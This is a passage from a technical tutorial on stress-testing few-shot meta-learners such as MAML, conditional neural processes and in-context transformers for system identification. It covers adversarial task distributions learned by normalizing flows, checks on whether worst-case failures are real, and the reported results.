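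The right value of λ also depends on the scale of the losses. Doubling the two-weight learner's amplitudes makes every loss in the table four times as large, which raises the hardest task's share at λ = 0.3 from 0.74 to 0.92. Peroni and colleagues avoid this by fixing a limit on the divergence and using bisection to find the η that meets it. Rescaling the losses then changes η but not the shares.

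#### Weighting tasks without a flow

When the learner is frozen, a tester can apply any of these rules by drawing a few thousand tasks from the base distribution, measuring the learner's loss on each, computing the weights and resampling. Resampling can only return tasks already in the sample, so a rare hard region may be represented by two or three tasks repeated many times. A flow or another generator can produce new tasks in that region.

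*Modeling the Second Player in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Michel, Hashimoto and Neubig, 2021) combines the two approaches for text classifiers. The adversary is a language model that assigns a probability to each labelled sentence, and the ideal adversary is given by the exponential rule. Michel et al. expected high variance to make score-function updates unstable, so they fit the adversary to real training sentences weighted by the exponential of their loss. They call this a rather crude approximation, but found that it made training much more stable and still gave useful adversaries.

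Michel and colleagues also reject any adversary with an estimated divergence above ln 10. An adversary that spreads all its probability evenly over a tenth of the data has exactly this divergence, so their cutoff allows about as large a shift as CVaR at α = 0.9. This comparison may help a tester who has to choose a limit but finds units of divergence unintuitive.

### What the learned distributions looked like

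For sine curves, Wang and colleagues' flow moved probability towards amplitudes from 3 to 5 with phases from 0 to 1. This region has 13% of the probability under the uniform base distribution. They got a similar pattern when they started from a normal distribution, which gives the region only about 4%. This is some evidence that the pattern doesn't simply reflect the starting distribution.

For the pendulum, the flow assigned less probability to two opposite corners of the range, where the pendulum is either heavy and long or light and short. Wang and colleagues conclude that these combinations are easier to predict. The results for the acrobot's two masses were similar.

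They also report the entropy of each learned distribution for sine curves, which measures how widely it spreads over the range. The exponential of the entropy can be read as an effective area. This table gives that area as a percentage of the base distribution's:

| Base distribution | λ = 0 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 56% | 75% | 76% |
| Normal | 0.8% | 44% | 82% |

Without a penalty, the hardest distribution puts all its probability on the single worst task. At λ = 0, the flow collapsed to a diagonal band of the range. This *mode collapse* was far more severe when the flow started from the normal base distribution. The sine and pendulum maps described above used λ = 0.2. Wang and colleagues used λ = 0 in the robot experiments, so those distributions had no penalty to prevent collapse.

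If the adversary could reach its ideal solution, a penalty of 0.2 would not always prevent collapse. For example, the two-weight learner with a fixed phase and fixed support positions has a loss of 0.1125a². For amplitudes uniform between 0.1 and 5, the formula for q puts about 83% of the probability on amplitudes above 4.9. The learned flows were much more spread out. Their losses were different, so the comparison is loose, but a two-step flow's limited flexibility probably prevents some of the collapse that the penalty would allow.

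#### Reading the maps

The maps are weaker evidence about which tasks are hard than they look. They may favor large amplitudes largely because of scale. The flow also trained against AR-MAML while AR-MAML was itself changing, so the maps may not show which tasks are hard for other learners. For example, ordinary MAML's mean loss was only slightly higher on the learned sine distribution than on the uniform one.

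The flow itself may explain some of the empty corners. A planar step can slide points sideways by an amount that depends on their height, which turns a square into a parallelogram. The final rescaling then fits the parallelogram into the allowed range so that it touches all four sides, leaving two opposite corners empty. If the top of the square slides by the length of one side, the empty corners take up half the range. If it slides nine times as far, the points fill only a diagonal band one tenth as wide as the range.

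A flow can therefore empty two corners together even if only one of them is easy. This may have happened with the pendulum, because the same push accelerates the lightest, shortest pendulum 64 times as much as the heaviest, longest one, so the two are unlikely to be easy for the same reason. When the base distribution is uniform, the penalty should prevent completely empty corners, because an empty corner makes the divergence infinite. But Wang and colleagues' published code leaves the infinite terms out of its estimate. There are only two task parameters, so computing the loss on a grid of their values would quickly show whether both corners are easy.

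The rescaling also causes problems because it uses the smallest and largest values in each batch. Every batch then contains a task at each end of each parameter's range, however easy those tasks are. The same base task can also become different tasks in different batches, so the density formula is only approximate. Anyone who reuses the method should rescale with fixed limits.

### Hard regions that a flow can miss

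A flow needs task parameters that vary continuously, so it can't handle categorical ones such as alphabets or a table generator's choice of activation function. To handle these, Peroni and colleagues run a black-box search that tries 100 generator settings in each round, then use the exponential rule to weight each setting. This works for categories and for hard regions that are far apart, but it gives no probability to settings the search did not try.

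Even with suitable parameters, the flow's updates find only a local solution. The flow learns about a region only when it generates tasks there. If it gives a hard region 1% of the probability, a batch of 16 tasks misses that region 85% of the time. If the region's share falls to 0.1%, a batch misses it 98% of the time, and the flow may never return to it.

Wang and colleagues prove that training the flow and the learner jointly converges to a local solution, but only under conditions that a neural network is unlikely to meet. One condition is that the learner's loss curves upwards steeply in every direction around the solution. At their learning rate of 0.001, the second derivative would have to be at least about 290 in every direction, but large networks usually have many directions in which the loss is almost flat.

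Flows in general have difficulty representing separate hard regions. A flow is continuous, so it can bend and stretch a connected distribution but cannot split it. When a flow approximates two separate regions, it therefore leaves a thin bridge of probability between them. *Multimodal Scientific Learning Beyond Diffusions and Flows* (2026) describes such bridges in flows that model physical systems, and *Relaxing Bijectivity Constraints with Continuously Indexed Normalising Flows* (2019) proves that the bridge can vanish only if the flow stretches or squeezes some part of the space without limit.

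A thin bridge does little harm by itself, since it only adds a few easier tasks to the test set. The greater risk is that training goes wrong. In an experiment with two separate peaks, *Stochastic Normalizing Flows* (2020) found that the position of the bridge seemed to depend mostly on the flow's random starting values and hardly moved during training, so different runs gave very different results.

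This could help explain why Wang and colleagues' flow favoured only phases below 1, even though the two-weight learner does just as badly near π. Their network may have performed better on phases near π. The flow may also have concentrated on one of two hard regions and stopped generating enough tasks in the other. Wang and colleagues say the flow probably misses some challenging combinations.

More steps would make the flow more flexible but may not be enough when there are many task parameters. Kong and Chaudhuri prove that for some target distributions, the number of planar steps needed grows quickly with the number of dimensions. A tester can instead train several flows from different starting values and combine them, so that each can cover a different region. It also helps to draw some tasks in every batch directly from the base distribution and record their losses. If some of those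 tasks have high losses where the flow has little density, the flow has missed a hard region, and the tester can start another flow there.

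## Checking that a failure is real and finding its cause

A search or a learned distribution produces tasks on which the learner had high losses. Some of those losses may be due to chance, and some of the tasks may be too hard for any method. A sensible first check is to test the learner on the same tasks again, since this takes the least work.

### Re-testing on fresh draws

The highest of many noisy loss scores is usually above that task's true loss, because a task can rank as hardest partly through bad luck. Suppose a tester scores 490 tasks, and the learner's true loss is 1.0 on all of them. Each score is an average over 25 random draws of support and query sets. If the loss varies between draws with a standard deviation of 1.0, each score has a standard error of 0.2. With normally distributed errors, the highest of the 490 scores is on average 3.03 standard errors above the true loss,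 so the task with that score appears to have a loss of about 1.6.

The excess grows slowly with the number of tasks, from 2.5 standard errors for 100 tasks to 4.9 for a million. It is larger if the losses are skewed. With a single draw per task and exponentially distributed losses, the highest of 490 losses is on average 5.8 standard deviations too high.

The remedy is to score the chosen tasks again on support and query sets that were not used in the search. In the example, the second score averages 1.0. Real tasks differ in difficulty, so part of the excess usually remains in the second score. If the true losses also have a standard deviation of 0.2, noise accounts for half the variance of the scores. The highest score is about 0.86 above the mean, and the true loss on that task is only about 0.43 above it.

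The second score has a smaller, downward bias, because noise may have kept the truly hardest task out of first place. On average, the first score is above the highest true loss and the second is below it, so reporting both gives a rough range. A tail average is also biased upward. With 490 equally hard tasks, the worst tenth appears about 1.75 standard errors harder than it is.

Noise can also distort a comparison between learners. If two learners both have a true loss of 1.0 on every task, but their standard errors are 0.1 and 0.3, their worst measured losses will be about 1.3 and 1.9.

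### Trying a reference method

The tester then gives the same support sets to a strong reference method. For noise-free sine curves, a least-squares fit of u and v recovers the curve from almost any five points, so a learner with a high loss had enough information to do better. If the reference method fails too, the result is inconclusive, because a better method might succeed.

Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, show how much depends on the choice of reference. They trained transformers to recover linear functions of ten variables from examples. Each function's weights form a vector of length 1, and training used only functions whose vector lay within a certain angle of a fixed direction.

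Least squares needs ten noise-free examples to identify such a function. With fewer examples, transformers trained on a narrow range of directions beat least squares on new functions from that range, because they had learned which functions were likely. A tester who relied on least squares alone could wrongly conclude that no method could solve those tasks.

The Bayesian estimator that is optimal for the training range has a different weakness, which is that it gives zero probability to every function outside that range. Its best possible prediction there is the closest function inside the range. If the range extends 60° from the fixed direction and the test function is at 175°, that prediction has an expected squared error of 2.85, compared with 1 for always predicting zero. Some of the transformers beat this estimator outside their training range. When a hard task lies outside the training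 distribution, the reference method should therefore not assume that distribution.

### A separate search for each learner

An adversary fitted to one learner can find tasks that are easy for another. Suppose learner A has a loss of 3 on large amplitudes, learner B has a loss of 3 on phases near π, and both have a loss of 0.3 elsewhere. A search against A may return only large amplitudes with small phases, which would make B look ten times better, while a search against B could reverse the result.

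Each learner therefore needs its own search, with the same methods and number of evaluations. Testing each learner afterwards on the hard tasks found for the others is still useful. When Nugent and Deng did this for Chair-Full, the ratio of the best alternative's worst error to Simple-PAT's fell from 3.16 to 2.55.

A learner trained against an adversary also needs to be tested with a new search for hard tasks. It has already trained on that adversary's tasks, so a low loss on them is close to a training score.

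### Repeating the training

Two training runs of the same method can fail in different places, because they start from different random weights and usually see different tasks. The tester should repeat the training and the search with several seeds, then test each trained model on the hard tasks found for the others. If all the models fail on the same tasks, the cause is probably the method or the training distribution, but if only one does, something probably went wrong in that model's training run.

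Occasional bad runs are easy to miss. At the rate in Nugent and Deng's larger experiment (two bad runs in 15), three seeds would include no bad run 65% of the time, and five seeds 49%. Reporting every seed's result is better than reporting just the mean.

### Changing one thing at a time

Once a failure has passed these checks, the tester can look for its cause by making one change and keeping everything else fixed:

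| Change | Likely cause if the loss falls | What else could explain the fall |
|---|---|---|
| More support examples | Too little information | Extra examples also compensate for poor coverage |
| More inner gradient steps on the same examples | Too little adaptation | The original step size was too small |
| Meta-training with the region included | Poor coverage | More training overall |
| A larger model or encoder | Too little capacity | The larger model learns faster |

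To rule out the last two alternative explanations, the tester should keep the number of training tasks the same when adding a region and train both sizes of model until their losses stop falling.

The two-weight learner from the first section shows how this works on its original curve, 2 sin(x − 1):

| Test | Query loss |
|---|---|
| Five points, one step | 0.45 |
| Unlimited points, one step | 0.51 |
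| The same five points, three steps | 0.10 |
| The same five points, ten steps | 0.001 |

More support examples don't help here. The original five points happen to suit this curve, since random sets of five give an average error of 0.61. More adaptation steps remove almost all the error without new data, so the cause is too little adaptation. The other two changes are unnecessary because the training distribution already includes this curve and the model can represent it exactly.

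In real cases, the cause is often less clear. *Optimal Attention Temperature Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning under Distribution Shift* (2025) finds that a shift in the task distribution hurts mainly when there are few examples, and that more examples reduce the damage. So when loss falls as examples are added, the cause can be either poor coverage or too little information. The reference method helps to distinguish them, because if it did well with the original support set, that set already contained the information needed.

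#### When coverage is the cause

*The Lift Spectrum* (2026) gives an example of the coverage test from outside meta-learning. A network had to mark handwritten digits in images from a single-pixel camera. Its score (the overlap with the correct answer, out of 100) fell from 57.9 with little noise to 36.0 with more noise (20 decibels). After retraining on images with that level of noise, it scored 57.8, so the noisy images did contain enough information for the task.

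At 10 decibels, where the noise is stronger still, the retrained network scored only 33.5, while a network trained on the whole range from 10 to 40 decibels scored 49.9. The rest of the shortfall could be due to lost information or to the difficulty of covering the whole range with one network, and this test doesn't show which.

A gap in the training distribution does not always cause a failure. When the training range extended less than about 120° from a fixed direction, Goddard and colleagues' transformers did well only inside that range. With a wider range, they did well in every direction, including those missing from training. But in ten dimensions, a range of 120° includes 94% of all directions, and with noisy examples the threshold rose to about 135°, or 99% of directions. The results are therefore evidence only that the transformers can generalize across small gaps.

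The number of training tasks matters too. When trained on too few distinct functions, the transformers fitted those functions but failed on new ones, even inside the training range. In that case, the right fix may be to add more tasks from the same region instead of widening it.

Better coverage may not be enough to fix a failure caused by the architecture. *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (2025) studies regression tasks on which classical methods extrapolate exactly but transformers do not. Part of its explanation is that, under a distribution shift, the transformer's attention can concentrate on a few examples and neglect the rest.

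### MAML's short path

MAML starts every task from the same weights and takes only a few steps, so it can fail on a task whose solution is too far from those weights. Hoppmann and Scholz distinguish the weights this adaptation reaches from the best weights for the task. To measure the difference, a tester can train for longer from the same starting weights, using plenty of data from the hard task. If the loss becomes low, the network can represent the task, but the few-step adaptation did not reach good weights. If the loss stays high, the model may be too small.

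Besides distance, another problem is that one step can correct some errors much faster than others. In the two-weight example, the step moved u 90% of the way to its correct value and v only 42%. Along the slowest direction (a mixture of u and v), 73% of the error remained. A step size of about 1.8 instead of 0.5 would remove that error in one step, but it would overshoot along the other direction and make the error there 1.6 times as large as before. Several smaller steps would reduce both errors without overshooting.

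More steps can also make predictions worse. With few or noisy support points, the learner may start to fit the noise, so the support loss keeps falling while the query loss rises. Plotting both losses after each step shows when this begins.

### What a CNP loses in the average

A CNP has no inner steps to add. Its usual weak point is that it averages the support set into one vector, which can make different support sets look identical. *Characterizing the Representational Capacity of Neural Processes* (Young, 2026) gives an example with an encoder that returns (x, y). The points (0, 1) and (2, 1) average to (1, 1), and so do (0.5, 0.5) and (1.5, 1.5), so the CNP must make the same predictions for both pairs.

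Young proves that such collisions exist for any encoder once the support set contains more numbers than the vector. If each point has one x and one y and the vector has 128 numbers, as in Garnelo and colleagues' model, the theorem applies from 65 points onwards. Five points contain only ten numbers, so the theorem does not apply to 5-shot sine curves.

The sine example shows what the vector needs to contain. The CNP in the first section averaged only y sin x and y cos x, and it matched the two-weight learner after one step. Suppose its encoder also returns sin² x, cos² x and sin x cos x. For the five support points, the averages then give two equations:

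0.67u − 0.15v = 0.97

−0.15u + 0.33v = −0.71

The solution is u = 1.08 and v = −1.68, which gives the correct curve apart from rounding. Five numbers are therefore enough if the decoder can solve the equations. Here a larger encoder corrects the predictions, whereas MAML needed more steps to correct the same ones.

Young concludes that CNPs should suffice for few-shot regression on families with a few parameters. But the proof concerns what a CNP can represent, and training may not find the right encoder. In *Attentive Neural Processes* (2019), Kim, Mnih and colleagues found that neural processes often failed to reproduce even the support points. A larger vector helped until training became too slow. Replacing the average with attention, which weights the support points separately for each query, worked better. The original model also did less badly when the training curves were less varied.

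Kim and colleagues' finding suggests a quick test, which is to check the learner's predictions at the support points. If the data has no noise and those predictions are wrong, the learner has lost information it was given.

Gradient steps at test time may not recover lost information. *Learning-To-Measure* (2025) tried them with a CNP-style summary in a system that chooses which measurements to take. The gains were mostly modest and the system soon overfit, although performance on one medical task improved consistently.

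#### Wrong curve or wrong error bar

A high negative log-likelihood can come from a bad prediction or from a bad error bar. If a prediction is off by 1, the loss is 1.4 with a predicted standard deviation of 1, but 48.6 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The tester should therefore report the squared error as well.

*Three Costs of Amortizing Gaussian Process Inference with Neural Processes* (Young, 2026) identifies one reason neural processes give bad error bars. In a Gaussian process, a standard model of random smooth curves, the correct error bar depends only on the x values of the support points. A neural process calculates it from a vector that also contains their heights, so two curves with support points at the same x values can get different error bars. Part of this error may remain however many support points there are. Young recommends calculating the error bar from the x values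 alone and averaging products of features, much as the sine example did with sin x cos x. The first recommendation assumes that the Gaussian process is known. If the scale of the curves varies between tasks, the heights of the support points also help determine the uncertainty.

The training objective can also cause the failure. In *Rényi Neural Processes*, Wang, Zhao and Bonilla (2024) trained neural processes on one kind of random curve and tested them on another. The predictions were too smooth and missed the support points. They then kept the decoder fixed and retrained the encoder with a weaker penalty on differences between its summary of the support set and its summary of all the data, which improved the fit. The plain CNP has no such penalty, so this explanation does not apply to it.

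### What a random sample can guarantee

None of these checks shows that the search found the worst task. A random sample does allow a guarantee, but only about most tasks. Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, give one that allows for noise within each task:

1. Fix the required performance and the overall confidence level.
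2. Draw tasks at random and run the learner many times on each.
3. For each task, calculate a lower confidence bound on the average performance.
4. Count the tasks whose bound is below the requirement.
5. Use that count to calculate a minimum share of new tasks that will meet the requirement.

If there were no noise within tasks and every sampled task passed, the earlier formula for random draws would be enough. With 250 tasks and 99% confidence, it gives an upper limit of 1.8% on the share of tasks that fail. Schnitzer and colleagues also allow for some lower bounds being wrong. If each bound is 99.99% reliable, their formula raises the limit to 5.9%, so at least 94% of new tasks will meet the requirement. In their experiments, the guarantees held and were close to estimates from ten million runs per environment.

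For a few-shot learner, freshly drawn support and query sets could replace the repeated runs. The performance measure has to be bounded, for example the share of draws on which the loss stays below a chosen limit.

The guarantee doesn't limit how bad the results can be on the remaining 5.9% of tasks. It also holds only for the distribution the tasks were drawn from, and Schnitzer and colleagues leave shifts in that distribution to future work. If no task becomes more than three times as common, the failing share can at most triple, to about 18%. Tasks found by adversarial search can't be part of the sample, because they are not random draws.

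To bound the loss on the worst task, the tester must know how fast the loss can change between tasks. For the two-weight learner with fixed phase and support positions, the slope of the loss with respect to amplitude never exceeds 1.125. If the tester tries amplitudes 0.1 apart, including both ends of the range, the true maximum is at most 0.056 above the highest loss found. Testers seldom know such a limit for a neural network, and Nugent and Deng say they cannot assume one for theirs.

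### What to report

A report of a stress test should state:

- the task parameters, their ranges, any grouping of tasks and the base distribution
- the score, including α for a tail average
- the search methods, the number of evaluations and whether each learner had its own search
- the losses found during the search and on fresh draws, with the number of draws for each
- the reference method and its loss on the same support sets
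- the result for every training seed
- the number of support examples, the number and size of inner steps, and the size of the model or encoder
- whether meta-training included the region where the learner failed
- the results on a separate random sample of tasks, with a confidence interval
- that the worst loss found may not be the worst possible

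## Failures found in few-shot regression and system identification

Most worst-case tests of MAML and CNPs in regression use sine curves or small simulated machines. In 2020, Collins and colleagues trained MAML on 100 of their 490 amplitude slices. Of these, 95 were easy (amplitudes from 0.1 to 1.05) and five were hard (4.95 to 5). MAML sampled all 100 slices equally, so one training curve in twenty was large. The network was the one from Finn and colleagues' sine experiment, with one gradient step per task. After 70,000 training iterations, they tested it on all 490 slices:

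| Support points | Mean error | Error on the worst slice |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.02 ± 0.10 | 3.89 ± 0.83 |
| 10 | 0.66 ± 0.16 | 2.57 ± 0.70 |

The errors are mean squared errors, with 95% confidence intervals over three runs. With five support points, the error on the worst slice is almost four times the average. Some of that gap is probably due to chance, because 5,000 test problems split across 490 slices leave only about ten per slice, and the highest of so many noisy averages tends to be too high.

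Much of the rest may be due to the scale of the curves. A flat line at zero has an average loss of 4.25 over the whole range of amplitudes and 12.5 at amplitude 5. If the worst slice is near amplitude 5, MAML's error there is 31% of the flat line's, compared with 24% on average. With ten support points, the figures are 21% and 16%. Collins and colleagues similarly say that large curves are difficult because squared error penalizes a poor fit more when the curve is large. They also describe large curves as less smooth.

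The results table doesn't give the amplitude of the worst slice. If that amplitude was 4, which was missing from training, the error of 3.89 would be 49% of the flat line's, a much more serious failure. Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and mapped one trained MAML model's error over amplitude and phase. The error was higher at amplitudes above 2, which fits either explanation, since these curves are larger and nearly all of them were missing from training.

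The ranking by raw error could also hide a failure on small curves. At amplitude 0.2, the flat line's loss is only 0.02, so MAML's loss could be ten times higher and still be 0.2, far below the average.

Going from five support points to ten reduced both the mean error and the worst error by about a third. The similar drop suggests that errors in the worst slice mostly have the same cause as errors in the others.

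### Tests with a learned adversary

In 2025, Wang and colleagues removed the gap in the training range. They trained MAML on a base distribution of sine curves, acrobots or pendulums, then tested it on both that distribution and the adversarial one their normalising flow had learned. For sine curves, they drew 500 test tasks from each distribution, with five support points and five query points per curve. For acrobots and pendulums, they drew 100 test tasks from each distribution and recorded 200 movements per task under random pushes. They used ten of these movements as the support set.

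MAML's mean squared errors, averaged over five runs, were as follows. "Worst half" is the tail average at α = 0.5.

| Tasks and base distribution | Mean, base | Mean, adversarial | Worst half, base | Worst half, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sine, uniform | 0.499 | 0.508 | 0.858 | 0.883 |
| Sine, normal | 0.578 | 0.496 | 1.017 | 0.838 |
| Acrobot, uniform | 0.244 | 0.243 | 0.336 | 0.341 |
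| Acrobot, normal | 0.231 | 0.246 | 0.321 | 0.338 |
| Pendulum, uniform | 0.648 | 0.672 | 0.799 | 0.845 |
| Pendulum, normal | 0.596 | 0.664 | 0.715 | 0.861 |

The sine-curve results are weak evidence that MAML is robust. Its mean error on the adversary's tasks rises by only 2% when the base distribution is uniform, and falls by 14% when it is normal, but the adversary was trained against a different learner, AR-MAML, rather than to find the tasks on which ordinary MAML does worst. By the end of training, its tasks were no longer hard even for AR-MAML, whose mean error was 0.405 on them and 0.459 on the uniform distribution.

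In the table, keeping only the worse half of the uniform sine tasks raises MAML's mean error from 0.499 to 0.858, which is evidence that much harder distributions exist. However, this changes the task distribution more than the adversary did, because the adversary's distribution still had an effective area of 76% of the range. A fairer comparison is an adversary that spreads its probability evenly over the hardest 76% of tasks.

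The table gives a lower limit for that adversary. If the worse half has a mean of 0.858, the better half has a mean of 0.140. The hardest 76% consists of the worse half and the upper part of the better half, so its mean is at least

(0.50 × 0.858 + 0.26 × 0.140)/0.76 = 0.61

The learned adversary reached only 0.508. Part of the difference is luck. Some tasks are in the worse half only because their support points were badly placed, and an adversary that picks amplitude and phase can't control their placement. Even so, 0.508 is clearly not an upper limit on MAML's mean error under a shift of this size, let alone on its error on a single task. Finding such a limit would require a separate search against MAML.

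#### Odd results with normal distributions

MAML's error on sine curves is higher with the normal base distribution than with the uniform one, which is surprising because the normal distribution produces curves that are more alike. Always predicting the family's average curve, without using the support set, would give a loss of about 3.0 with the uniform distribution and 1.0 with the normal one. MAML's error is 17% and 56% of those losses, respectively. The reason isn't clear from the scores, but a learner that does this badly on its own training distribution is a poor choice for testing distribution shift.

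The pendulum with a normal base distribution shows the largest rise, 11% in the mean and 20% in the worst half. This may come mostly from the flow's rescaling step, which spreads every batch over the whole allowed range, whereas the normal distribution keeps most masses and lengths near the middle. Even an adversary that had learned nothing would therefore produce more extreme pendulums than MAML was usually trained on.

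#### What the machine scores measure

The acrobot and pendulum errors are hard to interpret because the comparison includes only versions of MAML. Without a simple baseline, such as a predictor that always repeats the machine's current state, it is unclear whether an error of 0.65 is good or bad.

The code may also be faulty. In the version printed in Wang and colleagues' appendix, the network appears to use the same output for the pendulum's angle and its angular velocity. The acrobot version appears to do the same for each of its two links. If the experiments used this code, some of the error would remain however well the learner adapted, which might help explain why the scores vary so little.

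In a related experiment, Lv and colleagues tested MAML and its robust versions on 529 unseen pendulums and found no significant difference between using 10 and 20 support examples. This suggests that too little adaptation or a limit in the network is a more likely cause of MAML's pendulum error than a lack of support data.

### A twentyfold difference between MAML and a CNP

Wang and colleagues also tested a CNP on 5-shot sine curves. Its mean squared error was 0.023 on the base distribution and 0.026 on the adversarial one. Over the worst half of tasks, the error averaged 0.041 and 0.045. The 0.003 rise in the mean is smaller than the standard deviation between runs on the adversarial distribution (0.004), so it may be due to chance. The adversarial tasks probably came from training against AR-CNP. If so, they differ from the tasks used to test MAML, and the base distribution gives a fairer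 comparison between CNP and MAML.

On that distribution, MAML's squared error is about 22 times the CNP's. The typical error in the curve's height is about 0.71 for MAML and 0.15 for the CNP, a factor of almost five.

The CNP's error was about 95% lower than MAML's, even though the CNP also had to learn from examples that the curves were sines. MAML's errors are therefore avoidable without knowing the family of curves in advance.

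This comparison doesn't show that learners that adapt by gradient steps are worse in general. MAML took only one step, with a step size of 0.001, a tenth of the size in Finn and colleagues' experiment. More or larger steps might close much of the gap, as extra steps did for the two-weight learner. The two networks also differ in structure, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of structure from that of the adaptation method.

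The CNP's errors are also no more evenly spread over the tasks than MAML's, as measured by the ratio of the average loss on the worst half of the tasks to the overall mean. This ratio is 1.72 for MAML and 1.78 for the CNP. It is 1.73 for the flat line, which learns nothing, because large curves have large losses. Differences in scale alone would therefore produce about as much unevenness as either learner shows.

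The CNP may still have rare failures that a sample of 500 curves missed. Squared error also ignores its error bars.

#### Random smooth curves

Wang and colleagues (2023) tested a CNP on curves drawn from a Gaussian process, which are more varied than sines. They measured the log-likelihood per point (higher is better), which takes the CNP's error bars into account. Over five runs with 64 curves each, the mean was −0.22, the average over the worst half was −0.50, and the worst curve scored −1.35.

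If the curves have a variance of 1, a predictor that ignores the support set and gives a standard normal distribution everywhere scores −1.42, so the CNP did hardly better than this on its worst curve. However, the number of support points was random, and the worst curve may be one for which the CNP received very few. A test with a fixed number of points would separate the effect of the curve from the effect of a small support set.

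### Tail losses in system identification

System identification means building a model of a machine or process from records of its inputs and outputs. The acrobot and pendulum tests are small examples. Rufolo, Piga and Forgione (2025) ran a larger test, with thousands of test tasks and much longer support sets, in *Distributionally robust minimization in meta-learning for system identification*.

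Each task is a random *Wiener–Hammerstein system*, in which a signal passes through a linear filter, then a nonlinear function, then a second linear filter. The filters have random orders from 1 to 10, and the nonlinear function is a small neural network with random weights. The input is white noise, a sequence of independent random values. Rufolo and colleagues scale every output to a variance of 1 and add measurement noise with a standard deviation of 0.01.

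The learner is a transformer with about 5.5 million weights. Its support set is a 400-step record of inputs and outputs. It then receives the first 30 steps of a new record, so that it can estimate the system's current state, and predicts the next 100 outputs from the inputs alone. Like a CNP, it adapts in a single forward pass and gives a mean and a standard deviation for each prediction.

Rufolo and colleagues compared two ways of training it. Both start from the same model, trained for 100,000 iterations, and continue for another 700,000. Standard training generates 32 systems per iteration and uses them all. Robust training generates 80 and uses the 32 with the highest loss, which is the worst 40%. (They call this α = 0.4, but it corresponds to α = 0.6 in the convention used here.)

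They tested both versions on 20,000 new systems. For comparison, they fitted a separate model to each of 2,000 systems by nonlinear least squares, with the correct structure given in advance. The scores are root mean square errors, and the tail is the worst 40% of systems:

| Method | Mean | Tail | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.088 | 0.173 | 0.050 |
| Robust training | 0.070 | 0.129 | 0.045 |
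| Least squares, structure known | 0.289 | 0.700 | 0.023 |

With standard training, the average error is 0.173 on the hardest 40% of systems, which implies an average of about 0.031 on the other 60%. The error on the hard systems is therefore more than five times as large. Differences in output scale can't explain this gap, because every output has the same variance.

Least squares has less than half the transformer's median error, so the transformer could do much better on typical systems. The largest least-squares errors are far worse than the transformer's, which Rufolo and colleagues attribute to fits that failed to converge. A high least-squares error is therefore not evidence that a system is too hard to identify. A system may be too hard only if both methods fail on it, so it would help to know how often that happens.

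The published histograms show how many systems have large errors, but not which ones. Slow filters are one possible cause of these errors. The filters' poles, which determine how quickly the effect of a past input fades, have magnitudes between 0.5 and 0.97. At 0.97, about 40% of an input's effect remains after 30 steps, so the short opening record may not be enough to fully determine the system's state. Plotting the error against the largest pole magnitude would test this.

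#### When the input signal changes

The largest failures appeared when Rufolo and colleagues kept the same class of systems but changed the input. They tried a multisine, which is a sum of sine waves with random phases, and a random binary signal, which jumps between two values. They also trained the standard version for longer, first to match the robust version's training time and then to match the number of systems it had generated. Each cell gives the mean error followed by the tail average:

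| Test input | Standard, 17 hours | Standard, 29 hours | Standard, 40 hours | Robust, 29 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White noise | 0.088 / 0.173 | 0.075 / 0.141 | 0.065 / 0.121 | 0.070 / 0.129 |
| Multisine | 0.151 / 0.292 | 0.132 / 0.253 | 0.119 / 0.232 | 0.130 / 0.240 |
| Random binary | 0.232 / 0.604 | 0.342 / 0.810 | 0.365 / 0.854 | 0.223 / 0.547 |

Two of the figures for standard training with binary inputs are inconsistent. A tail average of 0.604 over 40% of the systems would alone contribute 0.242 to the mean, more than the reported mean of 0.232, so the two figures can't describe the same set of systems. The overall pattern is still clear, because both longer runs did much worse on binary inputs than on white noise.

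With more standard training, the error on white noise fell by a quarter while the error on binary inputs rose by more than half. A tester who looked only at the average error on the training distribution would have seen only the improvement.

Rufolo and colleagues attribute the decline to *meta-overfitting*, in which the learner memorises training examples instead of learning what the systems have in common. Memorisation seems unlikely, because training keeps generating new systems and the error on unseen systems with white-noise inputs kept falling. They also describe the model as overfitting to the kind of input that dominates training, and this explanation fits the results better.

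Robust training beats standard training on every input when both run for the same number of iterations. With the same training time, it is still ahead, but only slightly on white noise and multisines. With the same number of generated systems, standard training is better on those two inputs. Much of the original improvement on them could therefore come from the additional systems and computation.

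On binary inputs, robust training has much lower error than the longer standard runs. But it had only as many weight updates as the shortest standard run, whose mean error was nearly the same (0.232 against 0.223), so it may have avoided the decline because it stopped earlier. Continuing robust training for another million iterations would show whether choosing hard systems protects against the decline in longer runs.

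#### How the robust version chose its tasks

Robust training normally ranks systems by negative log-likelihood, which takes the predicted error bars into account. When Rufolo and colleagues trained on root mean square error instead, the mean error on white noise rose from 0.070 to 0.079 and the tail average from 0.129 to 0.145, even though the test also used root mean square error.

They also varied the share of systems used for training. Training on the worst 20% instead of the worst 40% lowered the tail average slightly on white noise, from 0.129 to 0.125, and more on binary inputs, from 0.547 to 0.492. But it raised the mean errors, to 0.076 and 0.252. Training on the worst 60% raised both the mean and the tail average on white noise, to 0.079 and 0.134. Rufolo and colleagues say that repeated runs gave similar results, but the tables don't include the spread between runs, so the smaller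 differences may not be reliable.

#### A real circuit and a follow-up

The last test used recordings from the Silverbox, a real electronic circuit used as a standard benchmark. Robust training reduced the error by about 10% on a multisine signal and 8% on a signal that stayed within the amplitude range of the support data. When the signal's amplitude grew beyond that range, the two versions had almost equal errors, at 0.0109 and 0.0108 volts.

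The standard version's error was 59% higher on the full growing signal than on the part within the range. As with sine curves, this increase combines two effects, because the later part of the signal is both unfamiliar and larger.

Rufolo, Piga and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning for System Identification*, return to minimising the expected loss and examine what further training the learner needs when both the systems and the inputs change. Continuing training with the new kind of input and the original class of systems worked about as well as retraining on both new inputs and new systems. This supports the view that unfamiliar inputs, more than unfamiliar systems, can cause such failures. The result is also useful in practice because engineers usually choose the input signal and can include it in training.

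### Rarity, scale and difficulty

The failures on sine curves and in system identification have different causes. On sine curves, errors are highest at large amplitudes, mostly because of scale. The CNP has low errors on these curves, so they are not inherently difficult.

Rarity explains these failures less well than it seems to. Only 5% of the training curves in Collins and colleagues' experiment were large, but they account for 76% of the average training loss of a model that always predicts zero. Because the loss is squared error, these rare tasks have a lot of influence even when a learner trains on the mean loss, whereas a rare group of small curves would have almost none.

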